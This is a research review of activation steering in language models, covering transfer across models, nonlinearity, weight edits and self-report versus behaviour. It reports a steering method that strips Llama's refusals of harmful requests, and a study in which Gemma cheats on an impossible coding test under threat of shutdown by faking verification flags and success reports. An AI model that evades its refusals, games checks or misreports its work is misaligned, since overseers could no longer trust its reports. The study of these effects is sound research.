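The evidence that a recipe for finding directions transfers is much broader. The method in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues, is universal in the sense that the researchers used it to fit a new direction in each model. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports 512 concepts in five classes that include fears, moods and locations. Finding a direction took fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one graphics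 processor. Steering could make a model say that a satellite image of the Earth was part of a NASA conspiracy.

Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues also found that newer, larger models were more steerable. Newer models also differ from older ones in their data and post-training, so this doesn't show that size is the cause.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, studied one evaluative concept, pain, in 25 open models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and comparison sentences about, for example, fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. The pain direction is the difference of means between the two groups, after removing the main axes of variation among the comparison sentences.

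On held-out sentences, the pain direction separated pain from the comparisons with an AUROC of at least 0.91 in every model, and the smallest models did about as well as the largest. This separation is weak evidence of a shared meaning, because word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, reached 0.84 to 0.88 with the same method. Conversations provide better evidence. In all 25 models, activations lay further along the pain direction when a user insulted or gaslit the model than when the user described their own suffering. The word embeddings showed little of this gap.

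How distinct the pain direction is from those for other bad states depends on the comparison sentences used to build them. The average cosine between the pain and fear directions was 0.12 with the original comparison sentences, which include fear, and 0.58 when the researchers built both directions against neutral sentences. Finding the same result in 25 models therefore doesn't rule out an artefact, because the same method can produce the same artefact in each model.

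As steering strength increased, all the models responded to bland prompts ending in "I feel:" with a similar sequence: vague discomfort, then statements of worthlessness, then repetition or nonsense. The strength needed for each stage varied. The consistency of the text is impressive, but the prompt's wording invites a feeling and may explain part of it.

The choice tests cover only three Qwen 2.5 models, which Tagliabue and colleagues had first fine-tuned to stop denying that they have feelings. The models chose between a button that deletes the user's photos and one that does nothing. The 32-billion-parameter version chose deletion in 75% of trials under the pain vector, 13% under a random vector and 0% without steering. The figures for the 72-billion version were 51%, 11% and 0%. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered 32-billion version named the harmful one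 in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. The vector therefore seems to have disrupted the model's evaluation of the options rather than made it prefer harm.

The fine-tuning may also matter. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models without the fine-tuning chose deletion over the inert button even under a sham intervention. When the alternative was turning on a desk lamp, the 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the photos under both the pain and the sadness vector, with or without the fine-tuning. Tagliabue and colleagues had found this choice common under pain (83%) but rare under sadness (10%).

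Emotion vectors also recur across developers. The main axis along which they vary has a peak correlation with valence of 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. However, Gemma represents valence strongly in its early layers and much less in its later ones, while in Apertus the representation is absent early on and emerges around the middle layers. The method therefore transfers between these models only if the researcher searches for the right layer again.

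Even when a method for building directions works in several models, the directions it produces can respond to different texts. A small, informal experiment built a "pro-human values" direction in OLMo-3-32B from 135 pairs of replies, and invited the public to submit short texts that moved the model's activations along it. The experimenter then built directions from the same pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B and used them to score some of the submissions. Both Llama models moved the same way as OLMo on 80% of the 30 texts that moved OLMo furthest against human values, but on only 33% of the 30 that moved it furthest towards them.

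If added text generally lowers the score in the Llama models, that alone could produce this asymmetry, but it couldn't explain the rankings. Scores in OLMo and the larger Llama had a rank correlation of +0.43 among the anti-human texts and −0.45 among the pro-human ones. The best pro-human entries apparently relied on something specific to OLMo. With one set of pairs and 30 texts on each side, this is at most a hint, but a worrying one for anyone who wants to optimise a model's activations towards a "good" direction. The result also concerns how texts move activations, so adding the direction might not show the same asymmetry.

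### Size and architecture

The effect of size depends on what the researchers measure. Models with 2 billion parameters already separate pain from fear. The match between value vectors and Schwartz's circle tends to improve with size, though instruction tuning weakened it in the one model tested. Influence on choices shows no clear trend with size. Among the seven models in the valence experiment, the effect was robust in Qwen3-14B but not in Qwen3-32B. A concept may well be easy to find in models much smaller than those in which it guides choices.

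Mixture-of-experts models are the larger gap, since Gilg and colleagues' preference vector failed in the one they tried. Tagliabue and colleagues excluded such models so that every model would have a single residual stream at each layer, but mixture-of-experts models normally have one too, because the experts replace only the feed-forward networks. They differ in having a router, a small component that selects which experts process each token based on its activation. Adding a vector can change which experts are selected, so the vector's effect may jump at some strengths and be hard to predict from its effect at lower strengths.

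Mixture-of-experts models can respond to a single steering vector, at least for some behaviours. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction that reduces self-doubt in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning and translated it into larger Qwen3 models, including mixture-of-experts versions with 30 and 235 billion parameters. With its strength tuned for each model, the vector cut the number of tokens by 30–35% on a set of mathematics questions. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size. Reasoning length isn't a value-laden concept, but the result makes it less likely that the architecture alone explains the failure of the preference vector.

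Evidence from frontier models is even more limited, because adding a vector requires access to activations, which companies don't give to outsiders. Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues could not test closed models such as Claude. Anthropic's emotion vectors influenced the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so steering can work in at least one closed model. However, outside researchers can't repeat the experiment or try other vectors.

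Open models already allow a more informative test of why steering failed in Qwen-3.5-122B. A researcher could fit a map from Qwen to Gemma-3-27B on neutral text and use it to translate Qwen's preference vector into Gemma, where single vectors do control choices. If the translated vector steered Gemma, the vector would contain the preference, and the problem would lie in how Qwen responds to an added vector. If it still predicted Gemma's preferences but didn't steer them, the problem would more likely be the vector itself.

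## Counterexamples to linearity and curved alternatives

Even if Qwen-3.5-122B's preference vector represents the preference, adding it could fail to steer the model because the layers that process it are not linear. Adding the vector moves the activation in a straight line, but the effect on the output depends on how far the activation moves and on what else it contains.

### Why a straight push can have a bent effect

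Let f be the computation that turns a steered activation into some output, such as the gap between two logits. For small α,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJ(h)v

The Jacobian, J(h), measures how much the output changes per unit change in each entry of the activation h. In a transformer, J depends on h, and therefore on the context, so the same vector can have different effects on different prompts. If f were linear, J would be constant and the effect would not vary. The linear approximation also gets worse as the steering strength α increases. For a smooth f, the main error grows with the square of α, so doubling α roughly quadruples it.

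Normalisation is one source of nonlinearity. Most transformers rescale the residual-stream activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. If h = (0,10) is pushed along the first axis and then rescaled to length 1, its first coordinate becomes 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89 at strengths of 5, 10 and 20, whereas the first-order formula predicts 0.5, 1 and 2. At a strength of 20, the second coordinate also drops from 1 to 0.45, even though the push was only along the first axis. In a real model, the other coordinates carry the rest of what the model has computed about the text, so shrinking them may be why strong steering so often ends in repetition.

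Multiplication can cause a worse problem, because the same push can have opposite effects in different contexts. If the output is x·y, a push of α along x changes it by αy, which is +α when y is +1 and −α when y is −1. Such products are common, because attention multiplies activations together and so do the feed-forward networks of many current models. For example, the output might be how attractive a task is, with x measuring how cruel the task is and y equal to +1 for the villain Damien Kross and −1 for the default assistant. Adding cruelty would then make the task more attractive to Kross and less attractive to the assistant.

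The response is perfectly linear within either persona, so a test on one persona would show no problem. A test that mixed the two would show some inputs moving in the wrong direction, much as in the benchmarks.

When normalisation is the only problem, the steering direction is still right and a researcher only has to adjust the strength. No fixed strength works for the product, because the sign of the push has to change with the context.

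### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt searched for much more extreme nonlinearity in common language models. In one of two experiments, gradient descent found a single direction v and four strengths such that α₁v steers the model towards one task only, α₂v towards another, and so on. One of the tasks is negative sentiment, for which a language model judges the replies to prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop. Changing the task by changing only the strength conflicts with Olah's account of linearity, which requires that adding more of a direction only make its concept stronger.

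The other experiment contradicts Olah's claim about addition. One vector steers towards one task and a second vector towards another, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

The training objective rewarded a vector for raising the likelihood of the desired replies and applied a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Such penalties usually keep the steered model close to the original in other respects.

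It takes surprisingly little nonlinearity to produce both effects. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a common operation in neural networks, and suppose three units respond to an activation (x,y):

unit 1 = ReLU(x − y)

unit 2 = ReLU(y − x)

unit 3 = ReLU(x + y − 1)

Adding (1,0) to an activation of (0,0) switches on only unit 1, and adding (0,1) switches on only unit 2. Adding both gives (1,1), which switches on only unit 3. The steering strength α can select a task in a similar way, since ReLU(α) − 2ReLU(α − 1) + ReLU(α − 2) equals 1 when α is 1, but 0 when α is 0 or at least 2. A language model has thousands of units in each layer, so gradient descent has plenty of units from which to build such functions.

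### Are optimised vectors too unnatural to count?

These vectors may be artefacts of the search. The optimiser could adjust all 4,096 entries in a vector, and Hewitt required only four behaviours. Similar searches can find tiny changes to a photograph that make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Those changes show that the classifier can be fooled, but they are little evidence of how it handles ordinary photographs.

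Hewitt sees no reason to call differences of means more natural than optimised vectors, since an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. Hewitt also cites evidence that optimised vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt accepts that some definition of naturalness may exclude the counterexamples, but argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should give that definition and show that it excludes them.

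One possible criterion for a natural vector is that it is made up of features that represent its concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this by breaking steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into sparse autoencoder features. Across four steering methods and five layers, the expected features appeared among a vector's top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. By this standard, ordinary steering vectors aren't natural either, although the result could also be due to flaws in the autoencoder's features.

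The comparison with Schwartz's circle suggests that vectors built from activation differences are a better candidate. They partly reproduced the relations between human values, while the optimised vectors mostly did not. This difference makes the objection more plausible than Hewitt allows, but it doesn't show that differences of means satisfy scaling and addition.

Hewitt says the experiments don't rule out that some directions are truly linear. They also can't show how often an ordinary vector, such as one for security, would change meaning as its strength varies. The pain vector went from discomfort to worthlessness to nonsense as its strength increased, but this is hardly a switch to an unrelated task. Testing a set of difference-of-means vectors over the same range of strengths, and adding them in pairs, would measure how often meanings change.

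A developer who optimises a vector at one strength cannot yet be sure of its effect at half that strength or alongside another vector, and so has to test the exact combination of vectors and strengths that the model will run with.

### Overlapping concepts

Steering can also be unreliable even when every concept is a direction, because the directions may overlap. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts, each of which flips the sign of one coordinate in three-dimensional space. The concepts can change independently, and their directions are at right angles. In a plane, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other, however the plane is stretched. If the three directions are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart, each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so moving the activation by 1 along one direction also moves it by −0.5 along each of the other two.

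The example proves that concepts must overlap when they outnumber dimensions, but the overlap may be small. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions have cosines of about 0.016, so if 100 concepts with random directions were equally active, their combined effect on another concept would typically be only 0.16 of one concept's strength. Related concepts overlap much more. For instance, the directions for different kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B mostly had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6 with one another.

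The cylindrical representation hypothesis describes what this overlap does to a single input. Let r be the input's current activation and r_c one that produces fluent text expressing the target concept. The ideal push is

v_d = r_c − r = Σ αᵢaᵢ

where the aᵢ are concept directions and αᵢ is how much the change involves each one. This push is the axis of the cylinder. It usually includes other concepts besides the target. Suppose the target contributes (2,1) and all the others together contribute (1,−1). The ideal push is then (3,0), and the components at right angles to it, +1 and −1, cancel.

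Researchers compute a steering vector from many inputs, so it usually deviates from the axis for any single input. Gao and colleagues describe this deviation in a plane perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept and the other from the main variation among the remaining concepts. If the vector deviates towards the target more than towards all the other concepts combined, it falls in a "sensitive sector" and the target concept appears easily. Otherwise the other concepts delay or suppress it. In the two-dimensional example, the plane reduces to a line, and the vectors (3,1) and (3,−1) both have a cosine of 0.95 with the axis. The hypothesis predicts that (3,1) works better because it deviates towards the target.

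According to their proofs, one can estimate the size of the miss but not its sector. Suppose concept A lies along (1,0), B along (0,1) and C along the diagonal between them. An activation difference of (1,1) could be one unit each of A and B, or 1.41 units of C, and one can't tell which from the activations alone. If this is right, better training data would not make steering predictable for every input.

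Gao and colleagues report evidence for the cylindrical structure across 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods. The cancellation around the axis can't count as evidence, because when any vector is split into components, the parts of those components at right angles to it must sum to zero. The support therefore has to come from the sectors. These differ from input to input and can't be known in advance, so almost any failure could easily be explained afterwards by saying that the vector landed in the wrong sector.

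The hypothesis offers an explanation for why steering varies, but no remedy. It is a useful contrast to theories of curvature because it treats concepts as fixed directions. If overlap is the main problem, steering can remain linear but must be adjusted for each input.

### Steering towards several concepts at once

A developer would usually want a model to hold several values at once, such as honesty and kindness. If a researcher adds two unit vectors with cosine similarity c, each at strength α, the activation moves α(1 + c) along each vector. With c = 0.5, each concept gets one and a half times the intended push, and with c = −0.5 it gets half. Dividing both strengths by 1 + c corrects this, but opposing vectors then need larger pushes, which are more likely to damage the text.

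This correction deals only with overlap. In the product example, a push of 1 from (0,0) along either x or y alone leaves the output at zero, but both pushes together raise it to 1. The two directions are at right angles, so the angle between them would not have predicted the interaction.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues tried to steer several behaviours at once. Merging the vectors into one largely failed, while adding each at a different place in the network was more promising. Hewitt cites that study and one by Hong and colleagues (2026) as signs that steering with several concepts is hard to make robust, and notes that both offer techniques for improving it. Separating the vectors may reduce interference in the contexts where researchers tune them, but it doesn't ensure that any single vector represents the same concept in a new context.

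In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on summaries and emails. They examined separately whether a vector could express a trait at all, whether it worked on another task and whether it could be combined with others, and found that its effectiveness varied.

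### Steering along a curve

If activations for a concept lie on a curved surface, steering in a straight line will move them off it. For example, if all normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with examples lacking a trait around (1,0) and examples showing it around (0,1), the difference of means is (−1,1). Adding half of this difference to (1,0) gives (0.5,0.5), which is inside the circle, and adding twice the difference gives (−1,2), which is more than two radii from the centre. Later layers may never have received activations like these. Steering along the arc would keep activations on the circle.

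In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) built a method that follows such paths. It uses a version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main axes of variation in a set of points. This version, polynomial kernel PCA, in effect first adds products of the coordinates, such as x², xy and y² for a point (x, y), and then finds the main axes. A straight line in the expanded space can be a curve in the original one.

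Write φ for the mapping into this new space. The method takes the difference of means there, as a unit vector ẑ, and steers each new token by computing

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + r

where φ⁻¹ is an approximate mapping back and r is the part of h that the new space fails to capture. Adding r back keeps information that the curve has nothing to do with. The size and direction of the push now depend on h, even though α and ẑ are fixed.

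Raval and colleagues used a language model to generate 8,000 to 10,000 training conversations for each concept, based on the same kind of two-choice questions as the benchmarks. They then compared Curveball with ordinary difference-of-means steering in two small models. These are the largest increases, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
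|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |

Curveball beats linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons, but the Phi results are hard to interpret. Linear steering barely changed Phi's choices, yet it raised a judge's ratings of Phi's humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness by 61 to 90 points out of 100. Linear vectors can therefore work in this model, and the 91-point gap on corrigibility may be due more to a badly placed or badly scaled baseline than to curvature.

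In free text, Curveball steering was often no better than linear steering. In Llama, linear steering raised rudeness by 85.7 points and humour by 54.9, while Curveball raised them by 26.1 and 28.2. These results don't fit the abstract's claim that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering.

The direct evidence for curvature also has a weakness, because the measure behind it can be high even where the surface is flat. Raval and colleagues trained networks that compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them. For 500 pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. This ratio should be 1 in a flat space and is 1.11 for two points a quarter turn apart on a circle, but many pairs had much higher ratios. As the paper defines the ratio, however, the straight line runs between the compressed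 codes, while the path has the scale of the original activations. A network that tripled all distances when reconstructing activations from codes would therefore give a ratio of 3 in a flat space. The path length also increases wherever the networks disagree about how to reconstruct activations, whether or not the surface is curved there.

A better reason to doubt a single direction is that different groups of examples yield different steering vectors. The researchers divided Llama's activations for the non-corrigible answers into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors were far from the overall vector and formed their own groups, so a single vector is a compromise between several directions. This is consistent with the low directional agreement that Braun found in many datasets. The pattern could arise as easily from one label covering several behaviours as from a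 curved surface.

These results show that Curveball can fit a dataset better, but not that it generalises better, because the choice tests use the same kinds of question that shaped the curve. It may generalise worse, since a curve has more freedom than a line to fit peculiarities of its training data, and polynomials are often inaccurate outside the range where they were fitted. In an unfamiliar context, more of the activation might also fall in r, which the method leaves unchanged. A simple test would be to apply the curve under an opposing system message, as Tan and colleagues did with straight vectors.

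### Letting the context set the strength

A simpler remedy keeps the direction fixed and lets each activation determine how far to push:

h′ = h + (g·h)u

Here u is the direction of the push, and g, the "sensing vector", sets its strength based on the activation. This can solve the product example. With u = (1,0) and g = (0,1), the push along x equals y, so it changes sign whenever y does. The output then changes by y², which is +1 in both contexts. The remedy depends on whether g still measures y correctly in new contexts. It therefore partly replaces a control problem with a readout problem, and readout tends to generalise better than control.

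ConVA does something similar for values. It steers harder when its probe's score is low, and a gate switches the steering off for unrelated requests. In the most closely studied example, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics by editing its weights without gradient descent. Qwen often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

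Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is equivalent to steering with a context-dependent strength. The derivation is short. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one looping in each pair, and took the difference of means as the loop direction u. In a feed-forward network, neuron j adds its fixed vector wⱼ, times its activity aⱼ, to the residual stream. Astra replaced some of these vectors with

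wⱼ − c(u·wⱼ)u

With c = 1, the neuron writes nothing along u. Astra chose c = 6, so a neuron that used to write +1 along u now writes −5. The total change across the edited neurons is (g·a)u, where gⱼ = −c(u·wⱼ). The edit therefore has no effect when the neurons are inactive and counteracts them when they push the model towards a loop.

In Astra's own tests on training problems, accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the edit, c. Accuracy was about 9% before the edit and rose to 33%, 43% and 48% when Astra edited every neuron in two layers with c = 1, 2 and 3. It reached 55% when Astra edited only 64 neurons per layer with c = 6. A random direction gave 12.5%.

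Barry found that choosing g is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It looks for the smallest g that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount while hardly moving productive ones. These are the scores on MATH-500, school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction-following (IFEval):

| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
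| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear programme, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear programme, direction from Qwen's own text | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

The gain on IFEval is real transfer to another task, presumably because Qwen's loops are similar across subjects. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the edit further by training the sensing vector. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. Barry's last two rows show the same pattern, though the gap is only about four points on each mathematics test. A trained g should fit its training problems better, but only a gain on tasks outside its training would show that it also generalises better.

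### Comparing a fixed push with a variable one

The transfer to instruction-following doesn't show that the variable strength was necessary, because Barry also reports that a steering vector does the same job as the edit. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) gives further evidence that adding a fixed vector can work. Syed used gradient descent to train small sets of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers. The changes were concentrated in a few channels whose activity hardly varies, so they added nearly the same vector to every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, one in each of the first three layers, raised accuracy from 11.5% to 45.8% on 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

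The two kinds of push do better at different token limits. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, one of Syed's edits scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. With 32,768 tokens, Syed's scored 45.7% and Astra's 52.1%. Half of the answers with Syed's edit used fewer than 1,200 tokens, while the median with Astra's was 23,000. When the model finished, its answer was right 76.8% of the time with Astra's edit and 52.2% with Syed's. A constant push like Syed's encourages the model to stop early on every problem, including those that need more thought.

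On a programming test of 164 problems, the unedited model finished its reasoning on 61, compared with 105 with Astra's edit and only 36 with Syed's largest edit. This is the best available hint that context-dependent strength generalises further. But the two edits also differ in layer, direction and training data, and Syed showed a constant push only for a smaller edit. Varying g while keeping u and the layer fixed would be a cleaner test.

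Neither linear scaling nor overlap would predict the effect of combining the edits. Adding Syed's largest edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score from 52.1% to 62.2%, while adding it at full strength lowered the score to 49.7%. Yet the main vectors in Syed's smaller edit are nearly at right angles to Astra's direction, with cosines of at most 0.10. Even within a single edit, the effects of the parts weren't additive. With one part of a small edit, the model finished about 60 of 500 answers, and with the rest it finished about 65, but with both it finished more than 340. The response seems to have a threshold, so testing each part alone would have led a researcher to badly underestimate their combined effect.

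### From activations back to weights

Letting steering strength depend on context makes steering slightly more like ordinary training. If a developer changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for an input h changes by ΔW·h. In Astra's edit this change always lies along u, but in general both its direction and its size can vary with h. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) derives the conditions under which steering can reproduce fine-tuning. The equivalence is a first-order approximation, like the expansion of f, so it is most reliable for small changes.

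*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* provides the most direct evidence that the extra flexibility can improve generalisation. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. It then subtracts one copy's weights from the other's to get a direction in weight space, and adds a multiple of that direction to the original model. When used to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment, the method often controlled behaviour outside the training distribution better than activation steering did, before general abilities declined. Unlike Curveball's main results, this comparison uses new kinds of input. The method requires two rounds of fine-tuning, and the result no longer corresponds to a single direction in activation space that a researcher could use as a probe.

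## Evidence on words and actions, and what it means for controlling goals

Researchers usually test steering methods on what a model says, such as its multiple-choice answers, its questionnaire responses or the tone of its summaries. A developer who wants to control a model's goals cares more about what the model does, and a model could describe itself as cautious while taking large risks.

### The same vector on questionnaires and tasks

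*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures words and actions under the same intervention. The researchers steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. In separate sessions, each model answered two questionnaires and played two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many cards to turn over when some bring a loss. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. The DOSPERT questionnaire asks about willingness to take particular risks. The BFI-44 questionnaire measures the Big Five personality traits, and the researchers converted its results into a risk-taking score.

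They built vectors with nine methods, which draw on four sources:

- instructions for the game, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible;
- the model's own choices, by comparing game boards on which it would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few;
- descriptions of people who take risks, with no mention of the game;
- Big Five profiles that don't mention risk at all.

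The researchers added each vector, then subtracted it, and called the difference between the two results the swing. They divided this by the standard deviation of the swings that random vectors produced, and counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 of these units. These are the median swings:

| Source of the vector | Risk-taking in the games | Self-reported risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
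| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires and in none of the 40 tests on games. Steering at up to eight times the standard strength didn't change this.

Vectors derived from instructions seemed to change both the model's words and its actions, but an instruction to flip as many cards as possible pushes the model towards large numbers as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for shortcuts such as favouring large numbers, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on the games, too little to pass the threshold, while the vectors derived from the model's own choices kept 74%.

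The vectors that moved behaviour were largely separate from those that moved self-report. Removing from a vector everything it shared with the other group left 92–102% of its effect. The researchers could therefore combine a behaviour vector B̂ and a self-report vector Ŝ, each of length one, into

v = (1 − β)B̂ ± βŜ

and rescale the result. Suppose behaviour depends only on the first number in an activation and self-report only on the second. With β = 0.5 and a minus sign, the combined direction is (0.71, −0.71), which makes the model play more riskily and describe itself as more careful. In the real models, the plus sign moved words and actions together in 91% of cases, and the minus sign moved them apart in 77%.

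The study shows convincingly that a vector can change a model's self-description without changing its play. Its evidence that the models have a general direction for risky behaviour is weaker, because vectors derived from the model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Such a vector may just make the model rate a board as safer. The games are also text, with single decisions and no real stakes, so choices in them are only slightly closer to real actions than self-descriptions are.

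Even this small step casts doubt on much of the evidence about value vectors. Steering towards care or security changed scores on moral and values questionnaires. Steering with personality profiles also changed such scores here, but it had no effect on the games.

### Values or vocabulary

A model refuses requests in words, so a vector may work by making those words more likely, even though refusing looks more like an action than ticking a box does. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, propose this explanation for steering with emotions. They built vectors for 27 emotions from 211,225 labelled texts, then found two axes among them, valence and arousal (from calm to excited).

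Steering arousal controlled refusal well in Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering arousal raised refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Raising it cut refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. The 5% figure comes from the strongest setting, where some of the output may have been abnormal. At two thirds of that strength, the refusal rate was still 59.5%. Steering along random directions changed refusal rates by at most 3 percentage points.

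The same axis affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they believe. On political questions, 78% of answers were sycophantic without steering, 84% with raised arousal and 61% with lowered arousal. Valence had less regular effects, and steering it in either direction reduced sycophancy. Sun and colleagues report that the effects replicated in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, although strong steering produced more abnormal text in Qwen3-8B.

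Their explanation, which they call lexical mediation, starts from the wording of refusals. "I can't" appeared in 77% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant replies. Words like "can't" and "sorry" lie towards low arousal and negative valence in the matrix that converts the final activation into token scores, so steering away from that region makes them less likely. When the researchers raised arousal, the probability of a reply opening with a refusal word fell from 89.6% to 65.4%, and refusals fell by a similar amount. But the two would fall together under any explanation, because a model that became willing to help for some other reason would also stop opening with "I can't".

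A better test holds the words fixed. Sun and colleagues clamped the scores of 21 refusal and compliance words at what they describe as their unsteered values, and measured refusal on HarmBench:

| | No steering | Arousal lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Words free | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| Words clamped | 26.0% | 44.0% |

The paper interprets the large drops from the top row to the bottom as confirmation. But clamping scores at their unsteered values should change nothing when there is no steering, yet it lowered the refusal rate by 60 percentage points. The clamp must therefore have interfered with the replies in some other way.

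The bottom row is more informative. Steering still raised refusal by 18 points when these 21 words were clamped, so it did not work only through them. It may have worked through other words, or through something besides vocabulary. Sun and colleagues say that lexical mediation may not be the only mechanism.

Two other studies suggest that steering vectors can do more than promote words directly. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced refusal steering through three model families and found that it worked mainly by changing the information that attention passes between tokens, and hardly at all by changing which tokens attend to which. Freezing the attention weights reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. This shows that later layers process the vector, though the result could still be no more than a preference for the words "I can't".

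*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives a clearer counterexample from backtracking. Vectors built from a base model made its reasoning-trained version backtrack, although they did not promote words such as "Wait". Vectors from later layers promoted these words but steered less well. Directly promoting words therefore can't explain every steering effect, and each behaviour needs to be tested separately.

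One way to distinguish a change in values from a change in vocabulary is to have the model answer with an arbitrary label and then reverse the question, as Berg and Kaiser did with their two zones. Testing tool calls would also work, because an agent can delete a file without writing anything that sounds willing.

Another way to tell whether steering changes a model's preferences is to check how it ranks options. Suppose steering adds 2 to the logit for "yes" on every request. A model that used to accept a request 50% of the time would now accept it 88% of the time, which looks like a change in its preferences. But if the model has to choose between two requests, the extra 2 applies to both and its choice stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of unsteered models. A researcher could do this for a model with and without steering and check whether the ranking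 changes.

### Side effects on cheating and belief

A vector that changes more than vocabulary may also change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an informal study of the small model Gemma-2-2B, put the model in the role of a coding assistant on its last of eight attempts at an impossible test, under threat of shutdown. The model could admit failure or cheat. The experimenter steered it with vectors for "calm and confident", and a Claude model judged 50 replies per setting:

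| Way to cheat | No steering | Away from calm and confident | Towards calm and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a flag that falsely marks the solution as verified | 26% | 4% | 44% |
| Copy the answer from a stored file | 46% | 0% | 8% |
| Send a false report of success | 56% | not tested | 43% |

With 50 replies each, the rise from 26% to 44% could just barely be chance, but the gap between 4% and 44% could not. A confident model may question itself less, much as steering towards high value suppressed backtracking. This could explain the rise, but not the second row, where steering in either direction nearly eliminated cheating. A developer who tested only that scenario would have concluded that calm and confidence make the model more honest.

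The evidence is weak in other respects. Two Claude judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, with a kappa of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The forum LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written work.

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) built a vector from replies that affirm the model's consciousness and replies that deny it. Adding this vector to three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters also changed their answers about other beliefs. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale. The average answer on life after death, where −1 means no and +1 means yes, rose from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. The models' answers also moved closer to people's across 95 questions from a large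 American survey covering values, religion, hope, feelings and freedom.

Kim and colleagues see this as the return of human-like beliefs that safety training had suppressed. A simpler possibility is that the vector makes the models agree more. It comes from comparing "yes, I am conscious" with "no, I am not", and they note that it moved answers in a positive direction on every survey item.

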